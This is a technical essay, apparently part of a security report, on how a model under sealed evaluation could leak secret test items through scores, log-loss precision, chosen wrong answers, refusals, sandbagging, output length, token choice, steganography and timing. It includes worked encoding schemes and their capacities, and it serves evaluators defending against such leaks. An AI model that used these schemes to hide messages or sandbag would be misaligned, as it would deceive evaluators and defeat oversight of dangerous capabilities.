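Malekzadeh and colleagues showed how much extra information a smile detector's single output can carry. An ordinary network recognised smiles with 92.2 percent accuracy. From its output, an attacker could correctly guess the person's sex 68.2 percent of the time, hardly better than always guessing the more common one. A network trained to leak this information raised the attacker's accuracy to 97.2 percent, while recognising smiles slightly better, at 92.4 percent.

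That network released *raw scores*, the numbers a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two raw scores. The network can therefore send a message by adding the same amount to both scores, which leaves its official answer unchanged. When the researchers released only the probabilities and kept the same training method and settings, the attacker's accuracy fell to 79.4 percent. Another training method brought the attacker's accuracy back up to 96.0 percent, while accuracy on smiles fell to 91.6 percent.

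Sealed evaluations are more likely to release an average over many items. A common example is *log-loss*. For each item, the grader takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and reverses the sign. The log-loss is the average of these numbers. A perfect model scores 0, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, proved that a single log-loss score can reveal the entire answer key if the attacker chooses the predictions carefully. Their method uses prime numbers. For three yes-or-no questions, the attacker can use 2, 3 and 5, submitting 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6 as the probabilities of "yes". If the correct answers are yes, no and yes, the predictions gave them probabilities of 2/3, 1/4 and 5/6, which multiply to 10/72. The log-loss is −ln(10/72)/3,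 or about 0.658.

The attacker sees only the score, 0.658, and works backwards. If the score is precise enough, multiplying it by −3 and taking the exponential gives 10/72. The denominator is always 3 × 4 × 6 = 72, whatever the answers are, so the numerator must be 10. The only primes from the list that multiply to 10 are 2 and 5, so the answers to questions 1 and 3 are "yes". Since every whole number has only one prime factorisation, the method works for a test of any length, and a version with powers of primes handles questions with more than two options.

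The proof assumes that the attacker sees the score with unlimited precision. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried the attack in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. The attack recovered every answer on tests of up to 10 questions and failed completely beyond 47. For noisy scores, they used more extreme predictions, chosen so that any change in the answer key would shift the score by more than the noise. This version requires the attacker to know an upper limit on the noise and check every possible key. With noise of up to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the longest keys it fully recovered had 12, 8 and 6 answers respectively. The largest noise level was about the size of the score itself. An attacker who can request many scores can recover far more answers. One such attack used 5,000 scores to recover all 25,000 labels in a set of film reviews.

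*On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a counting argument to show why precision matters. A score with *d* significant digits has at most 10^*d* values, so each digit adds about 3.3 bits. A log-loss with four digits can carry 13 bits, more than the total number correct on 500 items can, and one with 15 digits can carry almost 50. Releasing a second measure to the same precision roughly doubles the maximum.

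The prime-number attack doesn't transfer directly to a sealed evaluation, because its attacker lacks only the labels. The predictions depend only on each question's position in the list, so nobody has to read the questions. A tested party that got the answer key would have little use for it without the questions. A model that sees each item alone also couldn't carry out the attack as published, since it wouldn't know which prime to assign to each item.

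The model can read each question and often knows the answer, so it can use its confidence to describe the question. Suppose all 500 items have four options. On each hacking item, the model gives the correct option a probability of about 37 percent, which adds 1 to the total loss. On each chemistry item it gives 99.9 percent, which adds 0.001, and on each biology item 99.9999 percent, which adds 0.000001. On everything else it is practically certain and adds nothing measurable. If the harness reports an average loss of 0.24017008, the receiver multiplies it by 500 to get 120.085040 and learns that the test has 120 hacking items, 85 on chemistry and 40 on biology.

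The model sends three such counts at once, whereas a total of correct answers could carry only one. It does this without memory and without giving a wrong answer. Even on hacking items, it assigns 37 percent to the correct option and 21 percent to each of the others, so the correct option is still its most likely answer.

This version assumes the model knows every answer. One confident mistake could add 15 or more to the sum and make the encoded digits unreadable, and the smallest digits need more precise arithmetic than many models use. A coarser code would tolerate more mistakes but carry less information.

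Log-loss may soon matter more in safety testing. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using it to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's log-loss on text. If an inspector measured it on secret documents in an enclave, each document would be a shared context, because a model predicts each token after reading the ones before it. Pachocki's essay predicts further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70 on the log-perplexity scale (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The inspector would therefore also want a precise result, since placing a model within such a narrow range would take at least three decimal places.

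### The price of a distorted score

Signalling through right and wrong answers can greatly lower a model's score. The model that answered only the hacking items correctly got 121 out of 500, slightly below the 125 expected from random guessing. If it normally gets 450, it will fail the test or make somebody suspicious.

The tested party could reverse the code and have the model fail only on hacking items. If the test had 120 of them, the model would get about 346 questions right. With only 8, it would get about 443. Nobody else would notice such a small drop, but the tested party might miss it too, because it knows how well its model does on practice questions, not how well an honest version would have done on the secret ones. A score of 443 could result from eight hacking items or from a test that was slightly harder than expected.

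If the model must stay within 10 items of its expected score, only 21 totals are possible, and the most the score can leak drops from 9 bits to about 4.4. To leak that much, the model would have to control its total, and the receiver would have to know the expected score exactly.

Refusals have a more predictable baseline. A good model should refuse almost no ordinary questions, so a receiver can interpret any count from 0 to 20 refusals without estimating how hard the test was. This also gives 21 possible values. A person reading the transcripts would wonder why the model refused a routine physics problem, but a program that only adds up marks would not flag it.

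Keeping the total score steady does much less to limit how much information a list of individual marks can carry. Changing up to 10 marks out of 500 moves the overall score by no more than two percentage points, but there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to do it, enough to encode about 68 bits. This is a generous upper limit, because it assumes the receiver knows what all the honest marks would have been and the model can choose the changes as a set.

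A log-loss code may not reduce the model's accuracy, but it can leave other traces. In the example above, an evaluator who looked at the losses for individual items would find 120 of them at almost exactly 1. Subtler codes leave fainter traces. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that their leaking classifiers were usually less certain than ordinary ones. Training could reduce this difference, but it made the hidden message somewhat less accurate.

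### When a low score is welcome

In the cases so far, the tested party wanted a good score, but it may want a bad one on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that seems unable to help with a cyberattack may face fewer restrictions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which they wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A developer close to such a limit would have a reason to make its model look weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that developers could game the loss measure, and points out that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be terrible at predicting ordinary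 text.

Deliberate underperformance is known as *sandbagging*. If the tested party already wants its model to fail 50 items that it could get right, it can choose the 50 so that they encode a message, without lowering the score any further. The total score can also carry a message. If it can fall anywhere from 0 to 50 below the model's true level, it has 51 possible values, or about 5.7 bits. The pattern of failures may even look reassuring, because a model that fails every hacking question and does well on everything else looks just like one whose developer removed dangerous knowledge.

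Clumsy sandbagging is easy to spot. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a model instructed to underperform gave 58 percent of its answers as option E or F. Training can produce sandbagging that is much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of testers five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. At first, the testers classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models, partly because the team that prepared the models had given them distracting habits. After the testers were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

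None of these models was sending a message, which probably made them easier to disguise. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging was harder to detect when the model had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. A model that hides a message in its wrong answers can't imitate a weaker model exactly, because some of those answers have to depend on the message. But the testers had the weights and a weaker model for comparison, which is more than an evaluator normally gets in a sealed test.

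The most effective remedy in that study was to train the suspect model on one test item with a correct answer, which restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This would probably also disrupt a code that relies on deliberate failures, though nobody has tested it. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. The remedy also requires training a supplied model on a secret item, which brings back the risk of data traps.

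## Output length, chosen tokens and running time as signals

A model can also send a signal while getting every answer right, by varying the length, wording or running time of its answers. Only someone with the transcript can see the wording. The length may be visible from the size of encrypted traffic or from a bill, and the host of the machine may be able to time the work even if it receives no results.

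### Length

An answer ends when the model produces a special stop token. The model's weights set the probability of that token at every step, and the harness sets only the maximum length. If the maximum is 1,000 tokens, an answer can have any length from 0 to 1,000, which can carry at most log₂(1,001) bits, or just under 10. Over 500 items, the limit is about 5,000 bits, compared with 500 bits for a list of right-or-wrong marks.

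Training can make the length of a model's output depend on the content of the prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, fine-tuned four open models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights to summarise documents. In 2 percent of the training examples that asked for a short summary, they added a phrase such as "Tell me seriously" and replaced the short summary with a long one. After training, the phrase made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In models trained without the altered examples, it changed the length by less than 7 percent. The long summaries were as faithful to their sources as the short ones, so a quality check would have found nothing wrong.

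In another version, the word "Briefly" triggered the long summaries, and the effect spread to its synonyms. Normal models also wrote more when given some of these synonyms, but the altered models wrote much more. The spread to synonyms matters because an encoder for test items would have to respond to a subject, such as hacking, whatever words the question used.

Output length can also signal more than two values. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to write at three different average lengths depending on the prompt, with little or no loss of accuracy.

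Three levels are far fewer than 1,001, and language models are poor at counting their own tokens. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three models of 4 to 8 billion weights and found that their errors grew with the length of the text. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), models wrote a countdown alongside their text. GPT-4.1 did best at a target length of 16, which it hit exactly 89 percent of the time, but anyone reading the transcript would notice the countdown. *L1* (2025) instead trained a model to meet a requested length. The model missed by an average of 3 percent on mathematics, 21 percent on general reasoning and 41 percent on general knowledge. More training cut the last two figures to 11 and 24 percent.

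A tested party could allow for such errors by using fewer lengths. Suppose it uses eight, from 50 tokens to about 854, each 50 percent longer than the one before. Each answer then carries 3 bits, and 500 answers carry 1,500. The receiver would misread a length only if the model missed it by roughly 20 percent. That should be uncommon on mathematics questions but would happen often on general knowledge questions. If the model uses all eight lengths equally often, its answers average 308 tokens, which would look normal in an evaluation where 300 is typical.

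### Length through encryption and on bills

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that the encryption protecting web traffic adds only a small constant to the size of the data, so an outsider can still see roughly how long an answer is. McDonald and Bar Or could often tell from the size and timing of encrypted traffic whether somebody had asked a chatbot about money laundering, although none of the 28 models they tested was sending a deliberate signal.

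Sending tokens in groups doesn't remove the signal. *NetEcho* (2025) points out that an eavesdropper can still work out the total number of characters in each group. The character count gives only a rough estimate of the token count, but that is enough to read a code with eight widely spaced lengths.

If the enclave puts all the answers into a single encrypted file, an outsider sees only the total length. That total can be anything from 0 to 500,000 tokens, so it can carry at most about 19 bits. A model that sees each item alone can't aim for a particular total, but it can still reveal how many items are of a certain kind. For example, it could add 500 tokens to every answer about hacking. If the length of each answer otherwise varies randomly by about 100 tokens, the total across 500 answers varies by about 100 × √500, or 2,200 tokens. A receiver who knows the normal average length could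 then estimate the number of hacking items to within four or five. Padding every answer or file to a fixed size would remove this signal.

Usage records can reveal the length of a model's answers even if no one intercepts a file. Li and colleagues note that AI companies commonly charge separately for output tokens, often at five times the price of input tokens. If the tested party bills the evaluator for each request, its accounts department will learn the length of every answer. This would be a literal case of what Lampson warned about, a message hidden in the customer's bill.

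### Chosen tokens and the entropy limit

The model can leak far more information through transcripts. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(131,072), or 17 bits, so 150,000 tokens can carry at most about 2.5 million bits. The model could reach this limit only by using every token in the vocabulary equally often at every position, which would produce gibberish.

If the text has to look ordinary, the ceiling is its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are. When the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

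*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Suppose an honest model would continue "The compound is" with "highly" half the time, "very" a quarter of the time, and "quite" and "extremely" an eighth of the time each. The entropy of this choice is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. A sender can hide that many bits in the word, on average, by letting "highly" stand for 0, "very" for 10, "quite" for 110 and "extremely" for 111. The bits of a scrambled message look random, so the next bit is 0 half the time, the next two are 10 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each word therefore appears exactly as often as it would in honest text.

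A simpler code that assigned two bits to each word would send slightly more data, but "quite" and "extremely" would appear twice as often as they should. When the honest model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, as it might after "carbon dioxide and carbon", the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Meier and colleagues trained their models to try to send a whole bit even there, which helps explain the odd spellings and capital letters in the models' output.

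At one bit per token, the 500 answers would carry 150,000 bits, or 300 bits each. This is probably too high for modern chat models. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) converted entropy into an effective number of equally likely choices per token. They found that training models to follow instructions and suit human preferences made this number two to five times smaller overall. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits of entropy to 0.26. If every token had an entropy of 0.26 bits, the 500 answers could carry about 39,000 bits.

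Entropy also varies widely between tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3 8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is just under one bit if the researchers used natural logarithms. The least predictable tokens included words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", and the most predictable included word endings and parts of formulas. A message that stayed within the entropy limit would therefore be encoded mostly in the linking words.

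The limit depends on how much variation in wording counts as ordinary for the secret model. An evaluator who has never seen an honest version of the model doesn't know this. The tested party could train the model to vary its wording more from the start, which would make room for a longer hidden message.

### Hidden messages and Cachin's test

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message so that nobody notices that there is one. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well it works, which Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, use to judge their own method. Let *P*c(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* in ordinary writing, and *P*s(*x*) its probability when the writing contains hidden messages. Cachin's measure, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

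*D* = Σ *P*c(*x*) log₂(*P*c(*x*)/*P*s(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If *D* is zero, the two kinds of text have identical probabilities, and no statistical test of the text can do better than guessing. Cachin called this perfect security.

For the four words above, the divergence is zero for the code that matches their honest frequencies and 0.25 bits for the code that uses each word a quarter of the time. Someone who knew both sets of frequencies would gain, on average, 0.25 bits of evidence from each choice among the words. After 40 choices, the evidence would typically favour the correct explanation by about 1,000 to 1.

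Yan and Murawaki's method treats the message as a whole number, so a 16-bit message is a number from 0 to 65,535. The sender divides this range among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A token with a probability of 65 percent, for example, gets the numbers up to about 42,598. If the message is 20,219, it falls in that token's share, so the sender writes that token. The sender then divides that share among the possible tokens at the next step, and continues until only one number remains. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the number. At each step, the sender also shifts the number by a pseudorandom amount, which the receiver can reproduce from a shared key. This keeps the token probabilities exactly as the model set them.

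With GPT-2, the method hid 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98 percent of the available entropy. Earlier methods with zero divergence used between 39 and 97 percent. Three people who tried to pick out the texts with hidden messages were right about half the time, about what guessing would give. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes another method whose capacity approaches the average entropy.

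No method can reliably hide a message that has more entropy than the text carrying it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the receiver can't always recover such a message. If they could, the text would compress the message further than information theory allows.

The tested party can't use these methods as published, because its receiver doesn't know the prompt and it doesn't control the sampler.

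### Control of the weights and control of the sampler

At each step, the model gives every token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities using

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Here *T* is the *temperature*, and higher values make the choice of token more random. A common sampler then gives each token a part of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, uses the seed to generate a random number in that range, and picks the token whose part contains the number. The weights determine the scores, but the harness sets the temperature and seed and runs the sampler.

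Someone who controls the sampler can pick any token without changing the model's probabilities, but someone who controls only the weights has to put most of the probability on the intended token and hope that the sampler draws it. The table below shows how reliable the weights-only method is when each token carries one bit and the only alternative is a token with the opposite meaning. The middle column gives the channel capacity, which is the most information that can be sent reliably with error correction.

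| Probability of the intended token | Channel capacity, bits per token | Chance that 32 tokens in a row are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Practically 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 97% |

Even at 75 percent accuracy per token, a 300-token answer could carry up to 57 bits if the model had two suitable tokens to choose from at every position. But the model would have to learn an error-correcting code as well as the message.

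Concentrating the probability can also be detected. Suppose an honest model begins its answer to an item with "The" half the time and "This" half the time. If the evaluator runs the item 20 times with different seeds, both openings should appear. A model that puts 99 percent on "This" to send a bit will probably use it all 20 times. Across 500 different items, the openings may still split evenly, because the model sends different bits on different items. To find the forced tokens, the evaluator would have to repeat items or look at the probabilities, and know how the honest model behaves.

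Raising the temperature weakens the signal, but the tested party can offset this in advance by training the model to produce a larger gap between raw scores. A gap of 4.6 between two raw scores gives the intended token a 99 percent chance at a temperature of 1, but only 91 percent at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 9.2 restores the 99 percent.

Under *greedy decoding*, the sampler always takes the token with the highest probability. An evaluator might choose this setting to make results easier to reproduce, but it also makes encoding easier. If "The" and "This" are almost equally likely, the model can send a bit by giving one of them 51 percent and the other 49, because the sampler will always take the more likely one. Repeating the item no longer helps the evaluator, since an honest model would also give the same answer each time, and the probabilities are close to what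 they would have been anyway.

Rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic somewhat limit signalling through chosen tokens. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding could change about 2 percent of tokens between runs with the same seed. An encoder would need a large enough gap between the scores of its top two tokens that rounding would not change which one is chosen.

Checking how a model's tokens were sampled doesn't expose an encoder in its weights. Rinberg and colleagues designed their system to catch an attacker who has taken over the computer that runs a model and uses the model's answers to smuggle out the weights. A separate computer reruns some of the answers with the same weights and seeds, and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced. With Qwen3 30B, this limited the attacker to less than 0.5 percent of the information that the answers could otherwise have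 carried. But the researchers note that it doesn't stop a model from leaking secrets as part of its intended behaviour. If the encoder is in the weights, the second computer will reproduce the hidden message and so won't flag it.

### Running time

A host that sees no text can still receive a signal if it can time each answer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, explain that a language model takes roughly the same time to write each token, so the total time reveals the answer's approximate length. They correctly identified the category GPT-4o had assigned to a text in about 75 percent of cases, using only its response times over the internet. They relied on accidental differences in length, but an encoder could deliberately choose differences that are easy to measure.

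At 50 tokens per second, for example, the eight lengths in the earlier code would take between 1 and 17 seconds. The two shortest would differ by half a second, which should be easy to detect if the harness runs one item at a time and the host can see when each begins and ends. Running time here reveals only the output length, so the limit is again just under 10 bits per item, even if the host can time every token. A host that already knows the lengths would learn nothing more from the timing.

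The host may see only when the whole evaluation starts and stops. At the same speed of 50 tokens per second, 500 answers of up to 1,000 tokens would take at most 10,000 seconds. If the host measures to the nearest second, there are 10,001 possible durations, so the total time can reveal at most about 13 bits. Running many items at once would also blur individual answer times, though the host could still learn something from the total. Fixed time slots would hide the differences in both cases.

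Some models could vary their running time without changing the length of their answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The router's behaviour depends on the weights, so the tested party could train it to treat hacking items differently. If the experts are on separate chips, sending many tokens to the same expert could slow the response by overloading one chip while the others sit idle. The effect would probably be smaller on a single chip. McDonald and Bar Or list this architecture among the factors that may affect response timing, but no published experiment seems to have used it to send a deliberate message.

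If the host could tell whether each token took a long or short time, this method could carry up to one bit per token, or 150,000 bits over the whole evaluation. That would require very precise measurements, and ordinary variation in the machine's speed could easily drown out the signal. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use timing at all, so their work doesn't settle how much would get through.

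A host could also watch the machine's power use. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites an attack that sent 1,000 bits per second through a power line by varying how hard a processor worked. That attack used its own software, whereas an encoder in the weights could change the workload only through what the approved program does with those weights.

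The institute considers a leak of a few thousand bits per second tolerable from data centres whose owners might secretly break an AI agreement. At 5,000 bits per second, copying the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but sending the 500 test items would take about 13 minutes if each had 1,000 characters at 8 bits per character.

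## How many bits get out and how many a test item needs

The ceilings so far are based on how many outcomes a receiver could tell apart. A real encoder makes mistakes, so the receiver learns less than the ceiling allows. How much the leak matters depends on the secret, since ten bits can identify the subject of a long exam question but even a hundred can't hold the question itself.

### The capacity of a noisy channel

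Let *X* be the secret and *Y* what the receiver sees. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures how uncertain the receiver is about the secret beforehand, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) measures the average uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information*,

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

If an item is equally likely to be about any of 1,024 topics, the receiver starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. A signal that always narrows the topics to 256 equally likely ones leaves 8 bits of uncertainty, so it conveys 2 bits.

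A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information per use that a sender can achieve by choosing its inputs. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that at any rate below capacity, a good enough code can make errors as rare as the sender likes if the message is long enough, and that no code can do this above capacity.

The two-group token code roughly resembles the *binary symmetric channel*, which flips each bit with probability *e*. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, each received bit has one bit of entropy. Part of that is only uncertainty about whether the channel flipped the bit, so the capacity is

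*C* = 1 − *H*(*e*), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

The fully fine-tuned Llama in *TrojanStego* got 97.1 percent of bits right on new prompts. With *e* = 0.029, *H*(*e*) is 0.19 and the capacity is about 0.81 bits per token. An error rate of 3 percent reduces the capacity by 19 percent because the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong. When Wikipedia text surrounded the key, accuracy was 71 percent, which gives a capacity of about 0.13 bits per token. Sending 100 bits reliably would take at least 123 tokens at the higher accuracy and about 760 at the lower.

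Both capacities are probably too high. The formula assumes each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but 12 of the 32 bits in each *TrojanStego* message never changed. If the model always got those 12 right, its error rate on the other 20 was 4.6 percent, which gives a capacity of 0.73. The 0.13 figure is even less reliable, because a model that had lost the key and leaked nothing could also have scored about 71 percent.

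The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but the errors in *TrojanStego* tend to cluster in a few messages. An error-correcting code can exploit short bursts of errors and do better than the formula predicts, but it can't recover a message that has failed entirely. A model that sees each item alone can't put a backup copy of item 12's message in its answer to item 13.

Error correction requires more output. In the simplest method, the model sends every bit three times and the recipient takes a majority vote. If errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from 2.9 percent to 0.25 percent and delivers 92 percent of 32-bit messages intact, but each message takes 96 tokens. Better codes need fewer extra tokens, though the model would have to learn to compute them while writing. Meier and colleagues suggest error correction as an improvement but did not train a model to do it.

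A sender could also use four groups of tokens and accept more mistakes. If a wrong token is equally likely to land in any of the other three groups, the capacity is 2 − *H*(*e*) − *e* log₂ 3, a case of the general formula Rinberg and colleagues use in their work on weight theft. Four groups would carry more than 0.81 bits per token if the model chose the right group at least about 76 percent of the time. Meier and colleagues expect extra groups to lower accuracy but don't report by how much.

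### When a single guess matters

Mutual information is an average, so it suits a sender who uses a channel many times. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that it is less useful for measuring what a thief learns, because the thief may see only one output. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) showed that the average can be badly misleading.

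To adapt his example, suppose a test item mentions one of 65,536 equally likely chemical compounds, numbered from 0. A selective encoder sends the exact number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise sends 1. A steady encoder always sends the last three binary digits of the number. The selective encoder conveys 2.17 bits of mutual information and the steady one conveys 3, so the steady one looks worse for the evaluator. But the selective encoder lets the receiver name the compound about one time in eight, while the steady one gives it only a 1 in 8,192 chance.

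Smith therefore measures the chance of a correct guess directly. Let *V*(*X*) be the probability that the receiver's best guess is right beforehand, and *V*(*X*|*Y*) the average probability that it is right after seeing the signal. The *min-entropy leakage* is

log₂(*V*(*X*|*Y*) / *V*(*X*)).

The selective encoder raises the chance of guessing the secret from 1 in 65,536 to 8,193 in 65,536, a leakage of 13 bits. The steady encoder still leaks 3 bits. The gap widens with longer secrets. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives the chances for a 64-bit secret as better than 1 in 8 with the selective encoder and 1 in 2⁵⁵ with the steady one.

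The selective encoder also lets a tested party tell which signals name a compound, so the party can collect an eighth of the compounds and ignore the rest. An encoder that always narrowed the answer to eight compounds would leak almost exactly as much by Smith's measure, but the receiver would never be sure of any of them.

Smith proves that if all secrets are equally likely and the program uses no randomness, the min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, the same formula as the ceilings for scores. His vote-counting example works like a test total. If each of 500 items has an even chance of being about hacking, the number of hacking items conveys about 5.5 bits of mutual information but about 9 bits of min-entropy leakage. Knowing that number makes a correct guess of exactly which items are about hacking 501 times as likely, but the chance started at 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰, so it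 is still practically zero.

The measure also works for the published token-code experiments, because they report how often the receiver recovers the whole key. There are 456,976 possible keys of four lowercase letters. If all are equally likely, recovering 56.1 percent of them in one try, the rate for the fully fine-tuned Llama on new prompts, means that about 18 bits leak through 32 tokens. The capacity formula would allow 26 bits. Part of the gap exists because the key contains only 18.8 bits of information, however many bits the model uses to write it. In the later experiments of Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, with 81 million possible keys, the same calculation gives about 25 bits per answer.

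Min-entropy leakage can still understate how useful a leak is to an attacker. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the test covers a particular toxin. Its best guess is "no", which is right 99 percent of the time, and a perfect signal would raise that to 100 percent. The min-entropy leakage is only 0.015 bits, and the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Yet a company that received a "yes" would know exactly what to prepare for. A generalisation called *g-leakage* assigns a payoff to each guess, so an evaluator could count a correct "yes" as far more valuable than a correct "no". Deciding what each secret is worth is hard, but an evaluator who uses a single count of bits makes the same decision implicitly.

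### Leaks that add up

If one release has *M*₁ possible outcomes and another has *M*₂, the receiver can see at most *M*₁ × *M*₂ combinations, so their ceilings in bits add. An evaluator who releases the number of correct answers and refusals (16.9 bits), a four-digit log-loss (13.3) and the total output length (18.9) lets up to 49 bits escape. The true figure may be lower because the numbers can carry some of the same information, as running time and output length do.

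Running the same weights on the same items again reveals nothing new if every step is deterministic. With random sampling, the receiver can average out errors over repeated runs, as *TrojanStego* did with majority votes. A model could also use its first sampled word to choose which part of a longer message to send, so that different runs yield different parts. Nobody seems to have trained a model to do this.

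Successive model versions are more dangerous because each one can carry a new encoder. Suppose the harness releases individual marks and the tested party gives each of 1,024 topics a ten-digit binary number. Version 1 answers an item correctly if the first digit of the item's topic number is 1 and fails it otherwise. Each later version does the same with the next digit. After ten versions, the receiver knows the topic of every item, apart from errors. Each version would fail about half the test, which would be hard to explain unless the company wanted low scores.

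How much the marks leak depends on what each version checks. Smith compares a password checker, which tests one guess at a time, with a binary search, which halves the possibilities at each step. If each of the ten versions checked only whether an item was about one particular topic, the marks would separate ten topics from the rest, and the chance of naming the right one would be at most 11 in 1,024. If each version instead reported a different binary digit of the topic's number, the marks would always identify the topic. Each version can leak at most one bit either way, so an evaluator can safely add up these limits, but the total may greatly overstate what an inefficient encoder leaks.

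New versions also let the tested party change what it asks about the test items after seeing earlier results, whereas a single encoder can report only what its designers thought to ask about beforehand. If version 1 shows that many items concern viruses, version 2 can carry a list of 1,024 topics within virology.

An evaluator therefore needs a total budget of bits for each set of items. All companies that use the same test should share one budget, since they could pool what they learned. The budget should cover every version, every statistic and every recipient who might pass results on. If at most *B* bits escape over the life of the test, the chance of guessing a secret with *K* equally likely values is at most 2^*B*/*K*. A budget of 50 bits would cover five releases of the total score. It would protect the wording of a long question very well, but it would not protect a fact chosen from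 a list of 1,024.

Rinberg and colleagues observe that stolen weights may be worthless if the theft takes years. Stolen test items may likewise be worthless once the evaluator has retired them. New items start with a fresh budget, but someone has to write them, and the tested party may have learned what kind of items to expect.

### The information in a test item

Stealing the wording of an item takes fewer bits than its length suggests, because language is predictable. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, an ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for it. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The receiver needs the same model to decode the message, and a company that supplied the model would already have it.

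A test item of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits in standard text encoding. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression with a language model shrinks text such as Wikipedia to about a tenth of its original size, which would bring the item to about 800 bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.79 characters per token for one model on web text. At that rate, the item has about 209 tokens, averaging 3.8 bits each.

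Other studies give a similar figure. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts and estimated that each letter carried between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits once they had seen the previous 100. Scheibner and colleagues found that four open language models also fell within this range after 100 characters. At that rate, 1,000 characters take 600 to 1,300 bits. The number of bits per character kept falling as the models saw more text, up to about 10,000 characters, so the opening of a short item takes more bits per character than the average for a long document.

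Computer code can take far fewer bits to send. A recent OpenAI model had a log-perplexity of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this measure uses natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 gives 1.1 bits per token. At that rate, 209 tokens would take only 230 bits. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. The figure is therefore a poor guide to exam prose, but it is relevant if the secret items are programming tasks. They also found that the measure had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. As prediction improves, the same secret text takes fewer bits to send, while the ceilings on how many bits can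 get out stay the same.

A company that knows the style of the items could compress them further. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues halved the compressed size of chatbot answers by fine-tuning the compressor on similar text. If the same held for test items, fine-tuning on practice questions might cut the 800 bits to 400. Having a model shorten chatbot answers before compressing them reduced them to about 3 percent of their original size. The same ratio would reduce the test item to 240 bits, although exam questions usually have less padding to remove than chatbot answers.

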